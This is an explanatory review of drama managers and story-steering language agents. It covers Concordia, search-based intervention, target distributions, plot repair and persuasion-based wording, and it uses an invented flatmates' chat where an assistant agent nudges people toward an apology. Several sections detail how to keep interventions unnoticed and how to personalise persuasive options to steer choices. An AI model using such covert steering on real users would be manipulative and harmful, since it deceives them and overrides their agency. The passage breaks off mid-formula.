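# Language agents that steer shared situations toward preferred storylines, and the risk of manipulation

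## What is a story-steering agent, and what is a drama manager?

A story-steering agent is a computer program that takes part in a situation with people or other programs, treats that situation as a story, and acts to make some continuations more likely than others. The programs discussed here are language agents, in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) observes a situation and chooses actions or messages over many turns. Software that steers stories is much older than language models. Since about 1990, researchers in interactive fiction, where the course of a story depends on what the player does, have worked on programs called drama managers. A drama manager monitors the story and intervenes to steer it toward an outcome its author would rate highly, ideally without the player noticing.

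A shared situation is a scene whose course depends on the choices of several people or agents, such as a negotiation, a game or a group chat. A storyline is a sequence of events with an expected ending. Steering means acting so that some continuations of a shared situation become more likely than others. This definition covers both asking two friends to make up and lying to them to get the same result, so steering is not necessarily manipulation.

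### An invented example

In an invented example that later sections return to, an assistant agent takes part in a flatmates' group chat. Two flatmates, Ana and Ben, have quarrelled over noise. Ben might apologise, both might accept a mediator, or Ben might move out. The agent interprets the situation as a quarrel that ends in reconciliation, and it prefers that Ben apologise.

"Reads" and "prefers" are shorthand. The agent reads the scene as a reconciliation story if the text that guides its next message describes the chat that way. It prefers the apology if its messages tend to make an apology more likely relative to the other two outcomes. Neither word implies that the program has feelings about Ana and Ben. The apology isn't necessarily good for them, either. If the problem is a thin wall and Ben's night shifts, an apology won't solve it, and both of them might be better off if they saw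 a mediator or if one of them moved out.

Ordinary help can look like story-steering from the outside. Suppose Ana asks the agent to find a mediator and it finds one. The agent has made some outcomes more likely, but it acted because Ana asked, and we don't need a storyline to explain what it did.

### The language agent's loop

Concordia, a software library for simulating groups of people with language models, shows unusually clearly how such an agent works. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). A Concordia agent receives all its observations as English sentences and stores them in a long-term memory. That memory soon grows too long for the language model to process at once, so the agent has components that each track one aspect of its circumstances, such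 as its plan, money or hunger. Each component searches the memory for relevant information and summarizes it in a short statement like "Alice is at work". The language model then receives these statements along with the question of what the agent does next.

In symbols, the agent draws its action $a_t$ at time $t$ from

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t))$$

where $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the collection of component statements, $f^a$ is a function that arranges them into a prompt (at its simplest, by joining them end to end), and $p$ is the language model. The sign $\sim$ means that the action is a sample, so the same statements can lead to different actions on different occasions. Each component $i$ renews its own statement in much the same way, except that it also consults the memory $\mathbf{m}_t$:

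$$z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t))$$

The model therefore chooses an action based on the components' description of the situation. If one component of the flatmates' assistant outputs "Ana and Ben are close to making up", that sentence can influence every message until the component revises it.

Vezhnevets and colleagues based their choice of components on the work of the social scientists March and Olsen, who hold that people generally act as though they were answering three questions: what situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here? Someone who recognises a classroom and recalls being the professor will know to start lecturing. The designers hypothesise that language models, having learned from an enormous amount of human writing, can give reasonably realistic answers when provided with an agent's history. They also list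 as an unsolved problem that the models probably reproduce stereotypes of human groups.

The assistant in the chat might answer that the situation is a quarrel between friends, that it is a helpful go-between, and that a helpful go-between helps them make up. The first answer introduces the storyline before the agent has considered any particular message. The storyline can then shape what the agent does without any scoring of outcomes. The Concordia paper describes its agents as completing a pattern from identity and experience, and they can run without any numerical reward.

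The library's implementation has since changed more than its underlying approach. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which two calls drive each agent, one to observe and one to act. Many components supply context, and exactly one turns that context into a single action. The paper's examples still include a component based on the question "What kind of person am I?"

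### From attempt to event: the game master

In tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, one participant, the game master, describes the world and decides the results of the other players' actions. In Concordia, the game master is a program built similarly to the agents. An agent can only attempt an action, by submitting a sentence such as "Alex makes breakfast", and the game master decides whether the attempt succeeds.

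It does so by working through a series of questions. What is the state of the world? Given that state, what comes of the attempt? Who observes the result? And what does the result do to the quantities that the experimenter has chosen to track, such as money or votes? The answer to the second question is an event statement, a sentence recording what has happened, which the game master draws from the language model:

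$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ holds the game master's own components, which describe the world, and $a_t$ is the attempted action. The event statement enters the game master's memory, and the agents who could have noticed the event receive an observation of it. Ordinary program code can handle part of the game master's work, such as stopping an agent in a simulated economy from spending money it does not have.

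If the flatmates are simulated characters, Ben's agent might submit "Ben knocks on Ana's door to apologise." The game master might then record that Ana opens the door, or that she has her headphones on and hears nothing. Both outcomes are plausible unless something already on record rules one out, and whichever one the model writes becomes a fact for everyone in the flat. A game master has this power to decide what happens even if nobody designed it to tell stories.

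Researchers use the arrangement to run simulated psychology experiments. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), a Concordia game master keeps track of the world and turns the characters' open-ended descriptions of what they do into outcomes that stay within the experimental procedure. The same program can also serve as what Vezhnevets and colleagues call a "narrative director". A drama manager must have a standard for what makes a good story, whereas a game master can decide what happens next without one.

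### Where the drama manager came from

The idea goes back to Brenda Laurel, who worked at Atari's research laboratory in the early 1980s. *1994*, from 50 Years of Text Games, describes the prototype she proposed there, a room of wraparound screens where a hidden human "Playwright" would change the images and send in live actors in response to the player's actions. Ray Bradbury agreed to be the first Playwright. Atari had disbanded the research group by early 1984, but Laurel continued the idea in her doctoral dissertation, finished in 1986, which replaced the human playwright with a program. *A Proposal for an Interactive Drama Architecture* (Magerko, 2002) quotes her definition of interactive drama. The player is a character whose choices affect events "just as they might in a play", while a "playwriting expert system" (a program that applies specialist knowledge) arranges events and directs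 the other characters to keep the action dramatically interesting.

Joseph Bates set out to build such a system at Carnegie Mellon University with a group called the Oz Project. His working notes of July 1990, which Abbe Don reprinted in *Interactive Fiction Part 2*, explain why this is hard. The author of a printed story fixes the order of events, but the author of an interactive one cannot know what the player will do, so the system has to "dynamically, and subtly, adjust the behavior of the world and its characters" during the story. According to the notes, the group had also begun to study how to tune the program's prose for "subtle emotional influence on the human player", much as a film uses music and lighting.

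Bates also compared the arrangement to chess. The player moves freely, and the director replies by "very gently pushing the elements of the world", as 50 Years of Text Games quotes him. The director wins if the finished history satisfies the creator's aesthetic goals, thereby "(presumably)" pleasing the player. The parentheses are Bates's own, and the qualification matters because nothing in the set-up guarantees that the player would have wanted what satisfies the creator.

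Before writing the software, the Oz group tested the idea with live actors. Wardrip-Fruin (2008) recounts the experiment in *EP 8.4*. A few boxes and chairs in a studio theatre represented a bus station, and actors played an unhelpful clerk, a nearly blind passenger and a young thief. An off-stage director, working from a graph of possible events, told the actors through headphones how to keep the drama moving. The participant knew only that she was to buy a ticket to travel to a relative's funeral. The clerk stalled, the passenger asked for help, and the thief's begging escalated into robbery at knifepoint. The clerk then offered the participant a gun. In the best-known run, she fired into the air, and the actor playing the thief dropped to the ground without waiting for the director's cue.

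Participants found all this gripping, but observers thought it dragged, and some got so bored that they lost track of events. Bates and his colleagues took the result as support for their design, in which a drama manager guides fairly independent characters around a player. It is decent evidence that steering can feel exciting to participants, but not that a program could do the steering. Skilled humans did every part of it, and one of the best moments came from an actor who ignored the chain of command.

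Accounts differ on who first proposed the drama manager. Riedl and Bulitko (2013), in *Interactive Narrative*, say that Bates proposed it in a 1992 article, which mainly urged virtual-reality researchers to look beyond the interface to characters and drama. Riedl, Thue and Bulitko, in *Game AI as Storytelling*, say that Laurel proposed it and Bates's group first investigated it. The second account fits the dates better.

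### The author's story and the player's freedom

Riedl and Bulitko use *Hamlet* to illustrate the conflict between a player's freedom and a coherent story. Suppose a player takes the role of Hamlet and kills Claudius in the first act instead of delaying for several acts. Shakespeare's play has no continuation for this choice. In a coherent story, as they define it, events build on earlier events until they reach a conclusion. A free player can disrupt this through ignorance, mischief, or a desire for a different story. An author could try to write a continuation for every choice, but the amount of material at least doubles at each branching point, and each player sees only one branch.

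Riedl and Bulitko define a drama manager as an "intelligent, omniscient, and disembodied agent" that monitors the virtual world and intervenes to drive the story forward. It commonly intervenes through the other characters, and the player should not be aware that it exists. It watches for plot points, the events that matter to the story. In the flatmates' case, the apology, the agreement to see a mediator and Ben's departure are plot points, while Ben buying milk is not. An author can also specify the order of plot points, so that nobody accepts a mediator before someone has suggested one. Nelson and Mateas, in *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead*, combine plot points with a list of actions the manager can take and a measure of story quality, which lets a program search for good interventions.

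The player may lose agency, the power of a participant's choices to change what happens next. A game can offer plenty of agency in small things and almost none in large ones. For example, the player may be free to walk anywhere and pick up any object, while the plot still arrives at the same castle. Perceived agency is the feeling of having that power, and it can differ from the power the player actually has. Thue, Bulitko and colleagues (2011) suggest in *A Computational Model of Perceived Agency in Video Games* that the feeling matters more to players than the actual power, and they model the feeling as depending on how much a player desires the outcomes of an action.

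The wording of the drama manager's task therefore matters. Riedl and colleagues want a structured story to unfold "without reducing the perceived agency" of the player. A program could meet that standard while taking away much of the player's actual agency, as long as the player never found out. That may be acceptable in a game. But Ben could be certain that apologising was entirely his own idea and still be wrong.

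### Narrator, character, participant

How much an agent can do to bring about the apology depends on its role. As a narrator, it can change the world without having to persuade anyone. If the flat exists only in a simulation, the agent can decide that Ana hears the knock, that the spare room Ben hoped to rent is gone, or that a storm keeps them both indoors for the evening.

A story-steering agent can be one of the characters. It might play a third flatmate who tells Ben privately that Ana has been miserable all week. It can speak and act within the fiction, but the game master decides what results from its attempts, and Ben can tell it to stop interfering. The bus-station actors steered as characters while a director spoke to them through earpieces, but a character can also steer without a director.

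An agent that takes part in a real conversation, like the assistant in the original example, cannot send a storm or hide behind a fictional role. It can only choose what to say and, to some extent, when to say it. It can summarise the quarrel so that Ben's part in it looks larger, propose an apology before anyone has thought of a mediator, or leave out a message that spoils the mood. These moves are small, but whether Ben apologises or packs his boxes, he does so in real life, and neither he nor Ana joined the chat to take part in a story.

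The classic drama manager sees the whole fictional world, can alter it, and works to a standard that an author wrote for people who chose to play. An agent that narrates a game can match this description closely. An agent that plays a character may have an author's standard and willing players, but it lacks control over the world. The assistant in the flatmates' chat may have none of these, yet it also nudges people toward an ending that nobody has mentioned to them. Is the drama manager a good model for all three agents?

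## How does a drama manager decide when to intervene?

The most closely studied drama managers decide by looking ahead, as a chess program does. Peter Weyhrauch developed this method, called search-based drama management, in a 1997 dissertation at Carnegie Mellon that built on Joseph Bates's comparison of the director to a chess player. Each time something important happens, the program works through ways the story could continue, scores the finished stories with a formula the story's author wrote, and picks the action with the highest expected score. Doing nothing is one of the options, so the program intervenes when stepping in has a higher expected score than leaving the player alone.

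An author has to give the drama manager a list of plot points, a set of actions it can take, a guess about how players behave, and the scoring formula.

### Plot points and actions

Nelson and Mateas tried the method on *Anchorhead*, Michael S. Gentry's Lovecraftian text-based horror game. The player explores a secretive town where her husband has just inherited a mansion. Nelson and Mateas reworked the second day of the story to stand alone and reduced it to 29 plot points, such as finding a safe, getting an amulet, and seeing an evil god approach Earth on a comet. Finding the safe takes a string of small acts, from walking into the right room to pulling out the right book, but the manager receives only the message that she has found it.

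The ordering constraints rule out only sequences that could not happen in the game's world, and some can be satisfied in more than one way. For instance, the player can ask a vagrant about a man called William only after she has heard of him, which can happen in any of three events. Many possible but dull sequences remain, so the scoring formula has to give them lower scores.

The manager intervenes using causers, deniers and hints. A causer makes a plot point happen, such as when the vagrant talks about his past without being asked. A denier makes one impossible, for example by turning the bookcase that hides the safe into an ordinary bookcase. Some deniers are temporary and are paired with an action that reverses them, so the safe might turn up later in a room the player hasn't visited yet. A hint makes a plot point more likely, such as when the vagrant mentions that the key to the crypt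 is in the basement.

In one exchange from the game, a shopkeeper opens a puzzle box for the player, and the manager responds by temporarily denying her the amulet in his display case. If she asks for it, he holds it up to the light, remarks on how nice it is, and absent-mindedly puts it back, so to her he just seems distracted.

Permanent deniers are risky even from the author's point of view. Suppose removing the safe gives the best story in 90% of cases, but this player's later choices lead into the other 10%. The manager cannot bring the safe back. Nelson and Mateas therefore prefer temporary deniers where the story world allows them.

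*Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management* (Nelson and Mateas, 2008) describes how the three kinds of action limit the player differently. A hint gives the player more reason to do one thing than another but leaves her free to ignore it. A denier takes away one of her options. A causer adds to the story while briefly removing her freedom to decide what comes next.

The manager responds only to plot points, so it can also miss the moments when a player most needs help. If she wanders around town for an hour without triggering a plot point, the manager receives no message and does nothing. Nelson and Mateas suggest treating a lull in the action as a plot point.

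### What the player will probably do

To look ahead, the program needs a player model, an estimate of what the player will do next. Weyhrauch's model, which most later work kept, is very simple: the player is equally likely to bring about any plot point that is currently possible, except that hints shift the odds. Roberts and Isbell, in *A Survey and Qualitative Analysis of Recent Advances in Drama Management*, explain the arithmetic. Every plot point has a coefficient, a hint multiplies the coefficient of its target, and the program divides each coefficient by the total:

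$$P(p \mid h, a) = \frac{c_p}{\sum_q c_q}$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the manager's latest action, $c_p$ is the coefficient of plot point $p$ after that action, and the sum covers every plot point $q$ that could come next. A denier removes its target from the sum. A causer gives its target a probability of 1 (Bhat, Roberts and colleagues, 2007, *A Globally Optimal Algorithm for TTD-MDPs*).

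Suppose the flatmates' quarrel were a game with three possible next plot points: Ben apologises, the two accept a mediator, or Ben moves out. If the drama manager doesn't intervene, each has a 1/3 chance. A hint at the apology with a multiplier of 3 raises its coefficient to 3 and leaves the others at 1, so the chances become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A denier on moving out rules out that outcome and leaves the other two with a 1/2 chance each. A causer for the apology makes it certain.

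The model's weakness is that the author makes up the multiplier, and nobody has checked that a hint triples the likelihood of a plot point. The model also gives a plot point on the far side of town the same likelihood as one in the next room. Nelson and Mateas acknowledge this and suggest simulating a player who moves at random through the actual map.

### Scoring a finished story

The author's taste enters through the evaluation function, a formula that rates a completed story along with the manager's actions in it. It is a weighted sum:

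$$E(h) = \sum_k w_k f_k(h)$$

Each feature $f_k$ measures one quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weight $w_k$ reflects how much the author cares about it. For *Anchorhead*, Nelson and Mateas included a feature for consecutive events in the same place, one for events that continue the same train of thought, and one for events motivated by earlier ones. For instance, finding a telescope with a missing lens motivates opening a box that turns out to contain a lens. Other features give higher scores to stories that mix the two subplots early and then settle on one.

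The formula is supposed to rate the experience of playing as well as the resulting plot, so some of these preferences would be odd in a novel. A novel can keep changing location without any problem, but Weyhrauch argued that in a game, a change of location at every plot point probably means the player was trudging around lost.

Two features deal directly with the player's agency. Weyhrauch's "options" feature uses a list of twelve goals a player might have in his test story, such as talking to a character called George about a new will. That goal is active from when the player finds a note about the will until she has the conversation or some event rules it out. The feature gives higher scores to stories with many active goals near the beginning and fewer near the end. Nelson and Mateas's "choices" feature counts how many plot points could have come next at each stage, given the causers and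 deniers in force. A program can compute it for any story without extra work by the author, but it counts trivial and important alternatives equally. The options feature comes closer to what a player would recognise as a meaningful choice, but someone has to write the list of goals.

### The calculation

The value of a partial story $h$ is the expected score of the finished story if the manager acts as well as it can from there on:

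$$V(h) = \max_{a \in A(h)} \sum_p P(p \mid h, a)\, V(h, a, p)$$

Here $A(h)$ is the set of available actions, including doing nothing, and $(h, a, p)$ is the history after the manager takes action $a$ and plot point $p$ follows. For a finished story, $V(h)$ is its score $E(h)$. The program takes the maximum over its own actions, which it controls, and the average over the plot points that may follow, which depend on the player. Averaging makes more sense here than assuming the worst, as a chess program does about its opponent's move, because a player usually isn't trying to ruin the story.

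A small table can show the calculation for the flatmates' game. In this invented example, the author scores a story 1 if it ends in an apology, 0.6 if it ends with a mediator, and 0.2 if Ben moves out. The story stops at any of these endings. The choices feature is 1 if all three endings are possible, 0.5 if two are, and 0 if only one is. The last two columns combine this feature with the story score, giving choices 15% of the weight in the first and 50% in the second.

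| Manager's action | Apology | Mediator | Moves out | Story score | Choices at 15% | Choices at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Hint at the apology | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Denier on moving out | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Causer for the apology | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A manager that uses only the story score makes Ben apologise, and it still does so when choices count for 15%. At 50%, it gives the hint and leaves the rest to him. With these numbers, the switch comes at a weight of about 19%, but the method gives the author no basis for choosing a weight above or below that.

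### Results with simulated players

Real stories are too large to calculate in full, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length. Weyhrauch did the full calculation for *Tea for Three*, a cut-down version of the commercial text game *Deadline*, by using symmetries to shrink the problem to a table of about 2.7 million entries. A table for the second day of *Anchorhead* would need hundreds of millions. His alternative, a sampling search, looks a fixed number of steps ahead, plays out a limited number of random continuations from there, and uses their average score as its estimate.

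To test a manager, researchers let it guide a simulated player many times and compare the resulting stories' scores with those of random, unmanaged stories. In *Tea for Three*, the average story under sampling search scored at the 97th percentile of unmanaged stories, close to the 99th percentile achieved with the full table. In *Anchorhead*, Nelson and Mateas reached only the 64th percentile.

They then tried giving the manager nearly complete control, with a causer, a temporary denier and a matching re-enabler for every plot point. The stories came out worse than with no manager. Since the manager can always choose to do nothing, this result points to a fault in the search. The search sampled only continuations in which the manager never acted again, so it could not plan a pair of moves such as blocking an event now and allowing it later. It also had just two seconds per decision. When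 Nelson and Mateas returned to the problem in 2008 and allowed a minute between plot points, a search that kept deepening in the background worked well on the same story.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management*, Nelson, Roberts and colleagues (2006) moved the heavy computation to before the game starts. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to high scores. Their program ran thousands of simulated stories and learned to estimate the value of each partial story from its estimate for whatever came next, using the actual score once a story ended. Training worked best when the simulated player sometimes deliberately headed for badly rated continuations, even though the test player did not.

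On the *Anchorhead* subplot that ends with a book in a sewer, the mean score was at the 66.4th percentile with search and the 72.2nd with a learned policy. The medians differed more, at 57.6 for search and 73.8 for the learned policy. Nelson and colleagues report a wider gap in another set of runs on a single subplot, with means at the 42.5th percentile for search and the 82.8th for their best learner. In *Tea for Three*, search scored slightly higher than learning, at 96.3 against 91.3.

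No person played these games. The percentiles come from the same formula that the program was maximising, so they show that a manager can raise an author's score when the player behaves roughly at random. Finding out whether people enjoy the managed stories more would require studies with players.

### Aiming for a spread of stories

When Nelson and colleagues gave their learned policy a full set of powers over *Anchorhead*, it scored consistently well, but the stories were "nearly all identical" because the manager had found a few good plots and made them happen every time.

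Roberts, Nelson and colleagues (2006) argued in *Targeting Specific Distributions of Trajectories in MDPs* that maximising story quality is the wrong goal. If some policy can lead every player to the same top-rated story, that policy is a perfect solution by this measure. Stories then vary only when the manager fails to control what the player does. They proposed that the story's author instead specify a target distribution, which assigns a probability to each complete story, or trajectory. The manager then chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that make the stories match the target over many plays.

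If $h$ is a partial story and $h'$ is the same story with one more plot point, the chance of reaching $h'$ is

$$P(h') = P(h) \sum_a P(h' \mid h, a)\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

where $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the manager takes action $a$ after $h$. The author's target fixes the left-hand side, the player model supplies $P(h' \mid h, a)$, and the program solves for $\pi$. Suppose the author of the flatmates' game wants an apology in half of all plays and each of the other endings in a quarter. The manager can achieve this by hinting at the apology five times out of eight and otherwise doing nothing. The chance of an apology is then $\tfrac{5}{8} \times 0.6 + \tfrac{3}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.5$.

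Some targets are out of reach. If the author wants Ben never to move out and the manager has no denier for it, no mixture of hints will bring the chance down to zero. In such cases the equations can give an action a negative probability, as if the manager had to undo it some of the time. The original algorithm replaced negative values with zero and rescaled the rest, which worked well in tests but came with no guarantee. Bhat and colleagues found a method that provably gets as close to the target as possible, where closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

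$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

between the target $p$ and the distribution $q$ that the manager actually produces. It is zero only if the two are the same. In their test stories the improvement over the older algorithm was minor.

Roberts and colleagues tried the idea on *Anchorhead* with 90 manager actions. Their target excluded every story that scored below 0.55 and slightly favored the higher-scoring stories among the rest. The manager produced almost no stories below the cutoff and a good spread above it, but it needed sampling search as a backup because players often left the part of the story tree computed in advance. A version that did nothing when this happened produced more bad stories than having no manager.

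### Does variety give the player agency?

Nelson and Mateas co-authored the 2006 proposal, but two years later they argued that its diagnosis of the problem was wrong. If the evaluation function rates experiences and includes a feature for the player's choices, a story forced on the player scores poorly, so maximising the score will not produce one. Many different experiences can also score highly, so consistently good scores don't require the same plot each time.

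Their other argument is about what agency is. The flatmates' manager could hit its target of a half, a quarter and a quarter with causers alone, by picking an ending at random with those odds and forcing it to happen. Over many plays the stories would vary as the author wished, but Ben would have no influence over any of them. Agency requires that players can get a different story by acting differently. Here the variation would come from the manager's random choice, so players who did exactly the same thing could get different stories. Nelson and Mateas point out that the randomness may even make it harder for players to work out what their own actions changed.

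Nelson and Mateas backed this up by counting interventions in the version of *Anchorhead* with a causer, denier and re-enabler for every plot point. The score-maximising manager and the distribution-matching manager each took about 15 actions in a story only 16 plot points long. Raising the weight of the choices feature from 15% of the evaluation function to 50% reduced both managers to about 5 actions per story.

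The experiment supports Nelson and Mateas's claim that the manager became less coercive when they changed what it optimised, but not when they changed the method of optimisation. The evidence is rough, though. Counting actions ignores how much each one matters, and five well-placed causers could settle a plot. The players were again simulated, and this version of the game had no hints, which Nelson and Mateas expect a real manager to use often. The 50% figure has no special standing, as they picked it to show that the weight matters.

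Nelson and Mateas have the stronger argument about agency, but Roberts and colleagues also wanted variety on replay, which the choices feature doesn't supply. A player who replays a game and does the same things will get the same responses from a maximising manager, and, as Bhat and colleagues observe, the game may come to feel predictable. Randomness helps with that. It also suits cases where someone outside the experience has a legitimate reason to spread people out. Cantino, Roberts and Isbell (2007), in *Autonomous Nondeterministic Tour Guides*, applied target distributions to museum visits, where everyone wants to see the most popular work and a crowd in front of it spoils the visit for everyone. Nelson and Mateas accept that use. The museum has a congestion problem regardless of what any one visitor wants, and a target distribution is a reasonable way to express it.

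### When the author has one story in mind

A search-based manager starts from a list of desired qualities and accepts any story that has them. Other managers start from an intended story and must handle a player who doesn't know it. They represent the story as a plan in which each event requires some conditions and creates others. A causal link connects an event that establishes a condition to a later event that depends on it. A player's action threatens the plan if it undoes that condition between the two events.

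In a published example, the player is a night guard at a bank. In the planned story, the owner comes in, fetches a key, opens the vault and takes the gold, and then the guard shoots him. Every step of the robbery requires the owner to be alive. If the player shoots him as he walks through the door, the drama manager can either create a new plot that continues from his death or make the shot fail by having the gun jam or the bullet miss.

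Mimesis, a system that R. Michael Young and colleagues built, can do either. As Roberts and Isbell describe it, the system must approve every character's actions, including those of the player's character, before they take effect. Researchers call this approach narrative mediation. To respond quickly, a system can work out in advance every way the player could break the plan and prepare an alternative for each. This automatically produces a tree of branching stories. Making some actions fail also keeps the tree from growing without limit.

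The Automated Story Director takes the more permissive route. Riedl, Stern and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Experience Management in Virtual Worlds for Entertainment, Education, and Training*, designed it to let the player's acts stand and to repair the story around them. It tries four repairs in order:

1. Keep all the remaining events and look for another way to establish the broken condition.
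2. Remove the events that depended on that condition, but keep the "islands", which are situations the author insists the story must pass through, and plan a new route to them.
3. Remove the dependent islands as well.
4. Throw away the plan and start again with another set of goals from a list that the author has ranked in advance.

If all four fail, the director stops managing and leaves the characters to act on their own.

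In their version of *Little Red Riding Hood*, the player is the hunter and can kill any character at any time. The islands require that Red and her grandmother each get eaten at some point, but they don't specify who eats them. If the player kills the wolf before he has eaten anyone, a fairy brings him back to life. If the player kills the fairy too, a monster called Grendel eats Red and her grandmother instead.

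Each of the hunter's actions here succeeds, but he still fails to protect Red. Compared with a jammed gun, the fairy gives the player more control over small events but about as little over what happens to Red. As long as the islands stay in place, the design protects the player's sense of agency more than their actual agency. The player changes something the author had insisted on only when a repair gives up an island or replaces the goals.

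Both approaches wait for the player to act. Magerko and Laird's Interactive Drama Architecture tries to intervene earlier, using a predictive player model to spot threats to the plot and making small changes before they happen. Its story events can also have time limits, so a player who is running late counts as a threat, as does one about to shoot the wrong person. In the simulated flat, Ben might be about to view a spare room across town. Mimesis could let him go and have the landlord turn him down. The Automated Story Director could let him move and arrange the apology over the phone. A manager like Magerko and Laird's would have Ana text him that morning to ask if they could talk, and he might never go to the viewing.

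### Going unnoticed

Early prevention appeals to designers because a player who never attempts the forbidden act never sees it fail. Roberts and Isbell's ten criteria for judging drama managers include "invisibility", which means that the manager "should not appear overly manipulative to the player". They rate Magerko and Laird's system as good on invisibility and call this its most significant quality. They rate Mimesis as poor because players can easily notice its interventions. For search-based managers, they say, invisibility depends on how the author implements the actions. These ratings are the judgement of two experts, who note that nobody had explicitly measured how much freedom players of Magerko and Laird's system felt they had.

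A system by Barber and Kudenko pushes players into soap-opera dilemmas, such as whether to betray a friend for personal gain, and tends to select the dilemma it predicts the player will find hardest. Roberts and Isbell grant that it forces players to make decisions, but they rate it well on invisibility because players expect that in a soap opera.

Search-based drama managers can also be designed to avoid notice. The author gives each of the manager's actions a "manipulativity" score for how likely the player is to notice something suspicious, and the evaluation function lowers a story's rating for high-scoring actions. Nelson and Mateas describe this feature as encoding "a preference for the DM's operation to be unnoticed" (DM stands for drama manager).

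Despite its name, the manipulativity score reflects how noticeable an action is, not how much it influences the player. The two often go together, since a subtle hint tends to be both weaker and less conspicuous than a causer. But if the manager removes the safe in *Anchorhead* before the player has found it, she loses everything that depended on it for the rest of the game, and the action can still score close to zero because there was nothing for her to notice. A clumsy hint from the vagrant scores higher, though it takes nothing away from her. In the flat, the manager could delete the spare room before Ben has heard of it and score almost nothing, while having a third flatmate tell him outright that he ought to apologise would score high, even though Ben can say no.

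The choices feature is meant to limit the manager's influence, and it does penalise the manager for the missing room. But it measures how many plot points are still possible, and a hint leaves them all possible. If the hint at Ben's apology had a multiplier of 100 instead of 3, the chance that he apologises would rise to 98%. He could still see a mediator or move out, so the choices feature would stay at its maximum, just as it would without a hint. If the hint were also too subtle for him to notice, the manipulativity feature wouldn't lower the score either.

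## How can a story system sway choices without removing any?

A story system can leave every option open and still make one more tempting, for example by having a character recommend it or by describing it in words that appeal to the particular player. Drama managers already gave hints that worked this way, but the author had to guess how strongly a hint would influence players. In about 2008, researchers began building persuasion techniques from social psychology into stories and measuring how often players made the intended choice.

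Persuasion seemed to offer a way to ease the conflict between the author's story and the player's freedom, the problem that Roberts (2008) took up in *Computational Influence for Training and Entertainment*. It could guide players without removing their options. A player loses an option if the vault won't open, but if another character talks her out of opening it, she could still have opened it.

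### Borrowing from social psychology

Much of this work relies on *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini about why people comply with requests. One of his principles is scarcity, which means that people want a thing more if it will soon be gone. Another is social proof, the tendency to copy what others do in the same situation. He also describes how people tend to stay consistent with what they have already said or done.

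*Using Influence and Persuasion to Shape Player Experiences* (Roberts, Furst and colleagues) reported a 2009 pilot study with an online story in the style of the Choose Your Own Adventure books, where readers choose what to do next at the end of a page. The results indicated that social influence could guide players' decisions. *Computational techniques for reasoning about and shaping player experiences in interactive narratives* (Roberts, 2010) then divided the process of influencing players into stages. The system picks an event to aim for, plans a form of influence that might bring it about, and fills in a language template to produce the words. In the flatmates' game, it might aim for Ben's apology, choose scarcity as the form of influence, and have a third flatmate mention that Ana is leaving for the weekend in an hour.

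Roberts and Isbell (2014), in *Lessons on Using Computationally Generated Influence for Shaping Narrative Experiences*, tested two programs that generate ways to influence players while the story runs, "with varying degrees of success". In their user study, influence brought the stories closer to the story author's goals, with no significant difference in how much control players felt they had.

In a small study, Figueiredo and Paiva led players down a chosen path by using the tendency to follow experts (*I want to slay that dragon*, 2010). Their follow-up, *I'm Sure I Made the Right Choice!* (2011), describes a system that selects persuasive manipulations as the story unfolds, to make players more likely to experience the story the author intended.

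Story authors set the goals in all of this work. Roberts also wanted methods that didn't need a model of how players behave. Hong Yu and Mark Riedl at Georgia Tech instead set out to learn which appeals work on which player.

### Several wordings for one branch

Yu and Riedl (2013), in *Data-Driven Personalized Drama Management*, start with a branching story graph, which maps plot points and the options that lead from one to the next. Normally, only one option leads to each next plot point. They allow several, each written to appeal to a different motive, and show the player only some of them. Their ten motives include safety, money, fame and friendship, as well as Cialdini's principles.

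The test story was *The Abominable Snowman*, a Choose Your Own Adventure book about a search for the Yeti. At one fork, the player has lost contact with a friend called Carlos, and an official advises her to photograph tigers instead of going into Yeti territory. The option to continue the search can be worded to appeal to friendship ("Carlos could be in danger") or to fame (she could be the first person to photograph a Yeti). One wording of the tiger option mentions that the pictures would sell for a good deal of money. Whichever Yeti wording she clicks, she gets the same next page.

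At each fork, the manager chooses a target plot point and predicts how this player would rate every wording. It then shows the highest-rated wording for the target and the lowest-rated wording for each alternative.

In Yu and Riedl's example, options k1, k2 and k3 lead to plot point 10, and j1, j2 and j3 lead to plot point 11. The predicted order of preference is

$$k_1 > j_1 > k_2 > j_2 > k_3 > j_3$$

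If all six were on the screen, the player would pick k1 and go to plot point 10. The manager's target is 11, so it shows only j1 and k3. She prefers j1 and goes to 11. If the target were 10, the manager could show k1 and j3. If a program with no target drew one k and one j at random, she would prefer the k in six of the nine possible pairs, so she would reach plot point 10 two times out of three. The manager can raise that rate to 100% or lower it to zero, provided its predictions are right and she always picks the line she likes better.

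### Predicting what a player will like

The predictions come from collaborative filtering, the method online shops use to recommend products based on the ratings of customers with similar tastes. Yu and Riedl recruited 121 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person read six stories from two books, making 726 play-throughs, and rated every option they were offered from 1 to 5 before choosing one. The ratings form a table with a row for each of the 214 options and a column for each of the 121 players. Many cells are blank because nobody saw every option.

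The most accurate of the four methods they tried fills in the blanks by assuming that a few underlying tastes explain the ratings:

$$R_{ij} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{4} W_{it} H_{tj}$$

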